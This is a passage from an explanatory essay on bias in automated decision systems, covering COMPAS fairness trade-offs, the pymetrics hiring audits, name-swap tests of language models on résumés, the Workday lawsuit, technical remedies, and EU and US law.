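Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the system was biased against Black defendants.

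Northpointe replied that the right test was precision, the share of people with high scores who go on to reoffend. Precision was similar for both groups, so a judge could read a high score the same way for either.

Underrepresentation is a poor explanation for the gap in error rates. Black defendants outnumbered white ones among the people scored, though the make-up of COMPAS's training data is not public. COMPAS also ranked pairs of Black defendants by risk correctly about as often as pairs of white defendants (62.3% and 62.5% of the time). When Ceccon and colleagues removed every Black defendant from a dataset on reoffending, the gap they measured hardly changed.

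### Why both tests could not be passed

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's complaint and Northpointe's defence were two results of the same arithmetic. For any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a system with a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups is applied to 1,000 people from each.

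| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| … and the system flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged, at 60% precision | 583 | 350 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **47%** | **20%** |

People who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though nobody has treated the groups differently. Equalizing the false positive rates requires letting precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, at the same precision, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

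Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. A simple version of the argument starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who do not, and require both to be the same in every group. Then

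p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and so p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the base rate must be too. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, for example, every group must have a base rate of 50%. The only exception is perfect prediction, where a is 1 and b is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

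More data could reduce the conflict by making predictions more accurate, but nobody can predict reoffending anywhere near perfectly. As long as the recorded base rates differ, a court has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the base rates as given. In the COMPAS data, these are rates of arrest, a proxy for crime much as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital system. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so.

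Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, and the theorem will apply, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Arrests seem to exaggerate drug offending by minorities in Oakland, but this is not true of every crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that for assault and robbery, arrest was generally more likely when the offender was white, possibly because police put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims. The pattern varied by place and offence, and the estimated effect of race changed with the sample of crimes. Anyone correcting the scores therefore has to establish the direction of the bias for each kind of crime,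 because a correction in the wrong direction would make the scores worse.

The theorem also doesn't establish which error matters more. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have done no harm, while a false negative may lead to another victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 times as harmful as a false positive. If the ratio is k, a court that wants to minimize total harm should flag anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + k). That threshold is 28% at the lower estimate and about 6% at the higher one. The 6% threshold would flag most defendants in Broward County.

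The effect of these errors also depends on how the score is used. If a high score added a year to a defendant's sentence, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If a high score instead brought help with housing or drug treatment, the same gap would favour Black defendants, and false negatives would be the more worrying error.

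### A popular but faulty benchmark

Researchers have used the data ProPublica published to test many methods for making predictions fairer. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the data. ProPublica kept people who had not reoffended only if it could follow them for the full two years, but kept people who had reoffended even if it could not. The extra reoffenders raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

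ProPublica's main finding still holds, because each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders, so having too many people from one group in the data barely changes it. Precision is calculated from both groups together, so the figures of 63% and 59% are probably too high. The surplus is a more serious problem for studies that used the files to examine precision or calibration.

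Other faults are harder to repair. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes objections by Bao and colleagues that the records of race are unreliable, the features are racially biased, and there is no trustworthy measure of actual reoffending. A method that equalizes error rates on these data equalizes errors in predicting arrests, but errors in predicting crime may remain unequal. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) says the data drew attention to the subject but repeats advice against using them to demonstrate new methods.

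### Use and restriction in 2025 and 2026

Predictions now also prompt traffic stops. In 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence plate camera records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags the vehicles for stops (Laperruque, 2026, *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*). In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the agency trains later versions on what these stops uncover, it will have the same problem as the patrols in East and West, because it learns nothing about the drivers it lets pass.

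The European Union restricts such systems more than the United States does. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so it mostly does not apply to forecasts about places.

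Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). In Britain, the civil liberties group Liberty wants mandatory independent testing before police use any AI system, and a ban on systems that prove discriminatory, according to its *Demand Limits on Police AI*. These tests would need a measure of crime that does not come from police activity, such as a survey of victims, because a system checked only against arrests could pass by learning where the police patrol.

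## Hiring tools and minority applicants

Employers know how the people they hired performed, but almost nothing about the people they rejected. A hiring tool trained on their records therefore reflects the choices of earlier recruiters. Some tools learn from past decisions about résumés, and others from data on the employer's current staff. In both cases, a group that recruiters seldom hired will be rare among the examples of success.

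One unusually well-documented company is pymetrics, whose tool replaces résumés with online games. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games, including one that measures their appetite for risk by having them pop balloons. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the company trains a model for each client. The client picks its best performers in a job, usually 50 to 100 people, who also play the games. Their results are the positive examples, and the negative examples are the results of people in pymetrics's database, who stand in for ordinary applicants. The model learns which ways of playing distinguish the two groups.

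An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 60% of group B play the balloon game cautiously, compared with 30% of group A, and caution doesn't affect job performance. If 48 of the 50 chosen employees come from A and two from B, about 31% of them are cautious. If B makes up 30% of the comparison set, 39% of that set is cautious. Because caution is less common among the chosen employees, the model learns to score cautious applicants lower, and so recommends fewer people from B.

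A larger sample would not help, because five hundred employees in the same proportions would produce the same 31%. The penalty arises because B is rarer among the employees than in the comparison set, and it would disappear if B made up 4% of both. Although B is underrepresented among the employees, the effect is closer to label bias than to the errors of a small sample.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

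American law looks at the results of a hiring process as well as its intentions. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both intentional discrimination and inadvertent discrimination that is unjustified or avoidable. Regulators look for the second kind by comparing selection rates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

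A ratio below 0.8 suggests "adverse impact", which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. The difference also has to be statistically significant, which a standard test judges from

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference counts as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 55 of 100 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.73 and z is −2.1, so the job shows adverse impact. If the employer instead selects 8 of 20 Black applicants and 11 of 20 white applicants, the ratio is the same, but z is only −0.95. An employer with few minority applicants can therefore have a large gap in selection rates for years without failing the test.

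Adverse impact can lead to an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. It also doesn't measure errors, because the rule doesn't test whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.

### Four million applications to 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. The models scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, on average about 58% of the applicants for a position. Positions averaged about 2,400 applications, so employers were unlikely to consider applicants the models didn't recommend.

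The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so the results for Black applicants come from 772 positions.

| | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
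| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so these counts include a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants.

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, not the share that the tool wrongly rejected. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes the 25.87% as a share of people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded at this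 stage. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, so these were not narrow failures of the rule. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 points.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and many lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. The researchers also do not know whom the employers hired. According to HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought*, games are a popular but not dominant way to screen applicants, so the results may not hold for tools that assess résumés.

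In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) argued that the most fundamental source of bias in hiring is the information employers rely on, beginning with résumés. Its games don't use names, schools or job histories, but they evidently still produce racial gaps. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

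### What caused the gaps

The study measured whom the models selected but did not isolate the reason, as Bana says in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). She guesses that some ways of playing act as proxies for race. For example, someone who lives near the poverty line may take fewer risks than someone who has never missed a meal. She adds that the workforces used to train the models probably weren't very diverse, though the researchers had no data on them.

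Only the second explanation concerns underrepresentation, and it could be tested. If it is right, impact ratios should be lowest where the fewest Black employees supplied the positive examples. But employers may be unwilling to reveal their employees' race. Wilson and colleagues give this as one reason pymetrics corrected for bias after training instead of during it.

The correction makes the results more puzzling. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a sample from its database, usually of more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each racial group. The company said it released only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Wilson and colleagues audited this process in 2020. They fed it manipulated employee data, some of it meant to produce a biased model, and could not get a biased model past the checks. Pymetrics paid their university for the audit and some pymetrics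 employees co-wrote the paper, but the auditors kept control of the tests and the results.

Distribution shift could reconcile the two findings. The auditors examined only the pre-release tests, and the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the database. Suppose a bank's model recommends 45% of Black people and 50% of white people in the database, a ratio of 0.9. If the bank's white applicants mostly come from business courses whose graduates play the games much as its employees do, the model might recommend 65% of them but still only 45% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.69. This explanation is an inference, since Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed the models.

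They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the gaps may reflect errors in assessing good candidates, real differences in what the games measure, or the games' weak connection to the work. Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This would supply the missing labels, as random lending would for a bank.

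### How averages hid the problem

Earlier audits by pymetrics found no adverse impact because they combined the results for all positions. In the table, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. The following invented example, with 100 applicants from each group for each job, shows how much combined results can differ from the results for individual jobs.

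| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10% | 30% | 0.33 for Group 1 |
| Job B | 50% | 30% | 0.60 for Group 2 |
| Both jobs together | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

Hiring for both jobs falls far short of the four-fifths rule, but an auditor who combined the two would find equal selection rates. If job A is in finance and job B is in a warehouse, members of Group 1 who want to work in finance gain nothing from being favored for the warehouse job.

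Complete reversals of this kind were probably rare in the real data, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. The figures fit better with dilution, where a large disparity in one job is averaged with small disparities in others. Suppose a tool screens equal numbers of applicants for each of ten jobs. For one job it recommends 20% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and for each of the other nine it recommends 56% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants. The combined rates are 52.4% and 58.2%, almost the same as pymetrics's, and they don't show that one job had a ratio of 0.33.

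Combining results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. For example, a tool might recommend 20% of applicants from each group for one job and 60% from each group for another. If four fifths of Group 1 apply for the first job, four fifths of Group 2 apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the combined rates are 28% for Group 1 and 52% for Group 2. An auditor using the combined rates would report severe adverse impact, even though the tool recommends both groups at the same rate for each job.

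Some audits of hiring tools still pool their results. New York City requires such audits, and Bommasani and colleagues note that its official guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers. A summary of an audit by Harver gives overall impact ratios of 0.967 for white applicants and 0.914 for Asian applicants. Even if these figures are accurate, an employer cannot tell from them how the tool treats applicants for any of its own jobs. However, many jobs attract too few minority applicants for a reliable test of each job separately.

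### One vendor and many employers

An applicant rejected by one recruiter can usually try another employer, but this is less likely to help if both employers use the same vendor. The vendor Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Someone who applied within that period to two companies using the same model would get the same score at both.

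Different models can also reject the same people. If decisions were independent, the chance of rejection from all of k positions would be

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where each s is a position's selection rate. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would fail every time. The real figure was 10%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own selection rate for this comparison and still found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every time, though only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so this is about 21 people.

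Hiring models do not have to be identical to reject the same people repeatedly. Suppose each model rejects the same fifth of applicants 80% of the time and everyone else 32% of the time. The overall rejection rate is about 42%, but 9% of people who apply four times will be rejected every time, and nearly all of them belong to that fifth. If ways of playing an assessment game that are common in a minority group put people in that fifth, members of the group will face the same obstacle at one employer after another.

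But the unlucky fifth might be less suited to the jobs, in which case independent recruiters would often reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies' rejections were nearly independent of one another, which Bommasani's team takes as a sign that using a single vendor causes the shared rejections. However, Kline's team designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because there were few differences in quality that could have led several employers to reject the same applicant. A fairer comparison would test the same varied group of real applicants with one vendor and with many.

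The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions they might plausibly want before their risk of being rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. 84% of the applicants had applied for only one pymetrics position, so repeated rejection affected few people in these data. It would matter more in an industry where one vendor screened for most employers.

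### Language models and names on résumés

Language models can rank résumés without any training on a company's own employees. Researchers usually test them for racial bias by changing only the name on a résumé. The method comes from experiments on human employers. In Kline's experiment, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of positions.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that three language models strongly favored résumés with white-associated names. The models converted text into vectors, which the researchers used to rank more than 500 résumés by how close each was to a job description. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. Black men's names never had an advantage over white men's.

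Other experiments with chat models found smaller effects. An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2025). The models scored women higher and Black men lower than equally qualified white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

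*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the opposite racial preference in tests of models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models showed little bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment on disability found the same two preferences on average.

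The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **The model.** Wilson and Caliskan's models only measure how similar two texts are. Chat models get further training to follow instructions and human norms, which may suppress a prejudice or overcorrect it.
- **The signal of race.** A name can also suggest a person's age or social class. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated race outright, which could make a model more careful, as it seems to have done in the dialect experiments.
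- **The task.** Ranking candidates can turn a tiny preference into a rejection, while separate scores leave room for ties. The instruction to accept only a tenth of candidates has a similar effect.
- **The measure.** The 85% is the share of tests in which white names had a significant advantage, not the size of that advantage. With enough comparisons, a very small difference can be significant every time.

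In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reported that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. A few trials with a Black name and a few with a white one could therefore produce different scores by chance, though this test was not about race.

An employer therefore cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another, or even to the same model with a different prompt. There is also little evidence that underrepresentation is the main cause of the bias. Wilson and Caliskan did find that a name's frequency in text affected the rankings, so rare names may be at a disadvantage for that reason alone. But Black-associated names are presumably rare in the training text of chat models too, and several of those models favour candidates with these names. The later stages of training seem more likely to explain the direction of the bias.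 Favouring Black candidates is not a solution either, because Title VII prohibits racial discrimination against anyone.

### The lawsuit against Workday

The most important legal test of these tools is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use. Mobley claims that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

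In May 2025, the court in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability.

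Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. It also argues that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on.

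As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027. The hearing on the class action is due the same month, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

The dispute over classes raises the same question as the audits: whether results from many employers should be combined. If Workday's customers configure its tools in very different ways, an overall selection rate would prove little for either side, and the evidence would have to come from individual jobs. Few applicants could afford to gather that evidence alone. If the tools work much the same way everywhere, one trial could settle the matter for all the applicants. Either way, the plaintiffs do not need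 to show that Black applicants were underrepresented in the training data, because a claim of adverse impact begins with whom a tool selected.

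## Remedies and their costs

According to Premise 4, a developer who finds a gap between groups should collect more data on the group that fares worse. This is good advice if a shortage of examples caused the gap, but it can waste money if the gap has another cause.

| Fault | Remedy aimed at it | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group that differs | Collect more, or give existing ones more weight | Correct labels, and people like those the system will assess |
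| One rule for groups that need different ones | Separate models or thresholds, or a more flexible model | Knowledge of who belongs to which group |
| False labels or a misleading target | New labels or a new target | A more trustworthy measure of the outcome |
| Thin or incomplete records | More information about each person | Consent and access to other records |
| A group recorded too often | Less weight on records from places the police watch most | A measure of how closely they watched |
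| An unacceptable use | No system | Another way to decide |

Finding out which fault a dataset has is the hard part. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", which they call preliminary, that combines measures of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies calculated from the dataset alone. On popular research datasets, it helped predict the risk of discrimination and how useful technical corrections would be. If a dataset shows that 42% of a group repaid their loans, the labels may be false or they may accurately record hardship, and it is hard to see how any calculation could tell which without outside evidence.

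### More data, or more weight on the data

Collecting more examples from a group can work well when the training data contain few of them. In the heart scan research, increasing Black people's share of the training data from zero to 25% raised the median score of the outlines on their scans from 0.924 to 0.956. But finding people from a small group is expensive. A study that recruits at random needs about 100,000 participants to include 1,000 from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Tan and colleagues add that developers have usually used up the data that match their own patients, so new data come from elsewhere. In their experiments, adding data from the worst choice of hospital lowered accuracy for patients of "other" ethnicity by 3.4 points.

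Reweighting makes the existing examples from a minority group count for more in training. If a hospital has 950 majority and 50 minority patients and gives the two groups equal total weight, each minority patient counts 19 times as much as a majority patient, and so does any mistake in that patient's record. Showing a network the scans of 15 Black people as often as those of 4,221 white people improved its results for Black people. Equal weighting did not help a mortgage model rank minority applicants, which it did correctly 84.0% of the time either way.

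Another version, called reweighing, also evens out the outcomes. Each record gets a weight that depends on its group and label:

weight = (size of group × number of people with that label) / (total × number in the group with that label)

In the loan example, 80 of 100 people in Group A and 60 of 100 in Group B would repay. Weighting the data brings the repayment rate to 70% in both groups. Group B's repayers get a weight of (100 × 140) / (200 × 60) = 1.17, and its defaulters get 0.75. If some of Group B's recorded defaults are false, the weights move the data closer to the truth. If all the defaults are real, the bank will expect 70% of Group B to repay when only 60% will.

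### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty over everyone. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the average penalty of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over f: max over groups g of [(1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the people in g]

The training program keeps a weight for each group. After each step, it multiplies the weight by e^(η × the group's average penalty), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have average penalties of 0.2 and 0.6, their weights become 40% and 60% when η is 1.

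In the invented hospital, a shared cutoff of 60 misclassified none of the 950 majority patients and 10% of the 50 minority patients. Group DRO applied to error rates would move the cutoff to 55, where the rate is 5% in both groups. Minority errors would fall from 5 to 2.5, but total errors would rise from 5 to 50.

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when a flexible model can serve both groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond men made up about 1% of the training photographs. With strong limits on the size of the network's weights, group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 38% to 87%, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 93.5%. Without those limits, accuracy for the worst-served group was 41% with both standard training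 and group DRO. The network had fitted almost all its training examples, so group DRO had almost no training error left to reduce in any group.

Results for medical images are less encouraging. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found that methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than simply balancing the data.

### Separate models and thresholds

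In the hospital example, separate cutoffs would reduce the minority's error rate from 10% to about 1%. Separate models did not help minority mortgage applicants, because their credit files contained too little information.

A separate threshold is easier to implement because the developer doesn't have to retrain the system. In the British police test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. Applying the higher threshold only to searches for Black women would avoid losing correct matches in other searches, but an operator would have to judge the person's race and sex from the picture.

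Changing the threshold does not give the bank the information it lacks. Suppose the bank wants to refuse only 10% of Group B's good borrowers, as it does in Group A. Because it can only sort Group B's members into high and low scorers, it would have to lend to about 31 of the 46 low scorers, of whom 12 would repay and 19 would default. If the bank gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, it would lose about 44 units on these loans, and 19 more people would have a default on their records.

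Race-specific thresholds may also be illegal. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden American employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### Labels, invented examples and doing without

Changing what the hospital system predicted removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients in the manufacturer's own test. Correcting labels can backfire, however, if the developer misjudges the error. In the earlier loan example, the records wrongly marked 30% of repayers as defaulters, and

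true repayment rate = recorded rate / (1 − share of repayers wrongly marked) = 42% / 0.7 = 60%

A bank that believed the records were wrong for 40% of people who repaid would calculate a repayment rate of 70% and make too many bad loans. If it checked 200 people known to have repaid and found errors in the records of 30%, the true repayment rate could still be between about 55% and 66% because of sampling error alone.

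Synthetic examples are useful when a developer knows how a group differs but has few examples from it. Twenty answers rewritten in the style of English learners changed the gap that an automated marker added on one science question from 0.97 percentage points to −0.14. But on another question, the added gap grew from 1.56 to 1.70. Tan and colleagues note that duplicating examples encourages a model to memorize the few people from that group in its data. A generator can add new information, but only what it has learned about the group from other data, which may be a stereotype.

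An organization can also decline to use a system. At the laboratory's rates, abandoning 1,000 police searches for Black women would prevent about 89 results that contained only wrong people, but would also lose 99 correct identifications. Whether that is justified depends on the crimes and on how carefully officers check matches. In hiring, someone still has to choose among applicants, and going back to human recruiters could make discrimination worse, since employers appear to penalize disabled applicants more than language models do.

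### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap by making a system worse for the group it serves better. Suppose a regulator requires each of the bank's two error rates to be the same for both groups, and the bank has no better information about Group B. The bank could keep 57% of its decisions about Group A and make the other 43% by a lottery that approves 43% of the people in it. Both error rates would then be 30% in each group. The bank would refuse 24 of Group A's good borrowers instead of 8 and make 6 bad loans to the group instead of 4. Nothing would change for Group B.

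Zhang and colleagues found that the methods which equalized results across groups on chest X-rays did so by making the results worse for every group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that this meets a mathematical definition of fairness but helps nobody. They recommend setting a minimum standard that a system must reach for every group.

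The levelling-down objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer has 50 jobs, rejecting someone from the favoured group opens a place for someone else, whereas missing a tumour in a white patient doesn't help a Black patient. Reporting each group's results before and after a correction, as well as the gap between them, would show whether the gap narrowed because one group did worse.

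### Objections to inclusion through data

In January 2019, the year after *Gender Shades*, IBM released Diversity in Faces to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It contained about a million photographs from Flickr, with measurements of facial features and skin colour and estimates of age and sex. In March, NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the people pictured for permission. The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which cover copyright but not the consent of the people pictured. Photographers who wanted pictures removed had to send IBM the links, but IBM had not published a list of the pictures it used. Illinois residents later sued IBM under the state's law on biometric data. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, so any benefit to the people pictured would have to come from other companies'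 products.

Asking people for consent doesn't settle whether collecting their data is fair if they are poor or misinformed. Google wanted its phones to unlock reliably for dark-skinned users. In 2019, workers told the New York Daily News that a contractor collecting faces for Google had sent them to find people with dark skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offer them $5 gift cards.

Data about a group can also help others exclude it. Katyal recounts how Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers hide ads from the groups they chose. The company removed the categories from housing, credit and employment ads after an outcry in 2016.

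Some critics do not want certain systems to become more accurate. The writer Zoé Samudzi argued in 2019 that Black people had little to gain from face recognition that could identify them more easily, given how the police would use it. Better accuracy would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would also make the technology more useful for tracking people at protests, and it would not change whom officers choose to scan.

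Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control the collection and use of data about them. One reason for it is what happened to the Havasupai, a small nation in Arizona. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the nation's ancient migrations, and the migration findings contradicted the nation's account of its own origins. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples. Individual consent is poorly suited to such cases, because a finding about a few dozen people can affect a whole nation, including those who refused to take part.

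The argument against withholding data is that doing so also does harm. The Navajo Nation, for example, suspended genetic research on its land in 2002, and genetic risk scores may be less reliable for a people missing from the studies. This argument is strongest for medicine and speech recognition, which members of the group would use for their own benefit, and weakest for surveillance, which other people use on them.

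Communities can sometimes collect the data themselves. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered about 310 hours of labelled speech from roughly 2,500 people in ten days and used it to build a speech recognizer for the Māori language. It has kept control of the recordings and lets others use them only on terms meant to benefit Māori. The method depends on an organization that people trust, and few minorities defined by disability or sexual orientation have a single body that could speak for them.

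### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's page, requires developers of high-risk systems to use "sufficiently representative" data and to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer that used healthcare costs as a measure of illness would have to consider whether they are a good one. The article also specifically mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they do in predictive policing.

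These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. For systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Ceccon and colleagues had already complained that the rules leave developers to guess what counts as a sufficient effort to find and correct bias.

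The permission to use sensitive data to correct bias has taken effect before the duty to look for bias. European data protection law generally restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The amendment replaced the exception in Article 10 with a broader one in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to organizations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require these others to look for bias.

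The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organization must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These safeguards reduce the risk of outing someone, but they also make small minorities harder to study. Two hospitals with 40 patients each from the same group could compare error counts but apparently could not use this exception to combine the patients' records. A developer that deletes the data after one correction may also have to collect it again to test the next version.

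### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal rule requiring training data to be representative. Its discrimination laws apply to the decisions made using AI systems, and the most relevant doctrine is disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that harms one group more than others can be illegal even without intent, unless there is a good enough reason for it. Bias caused by scarce data is usually unintended, so a victim who has to prove intent will rarely have a case.

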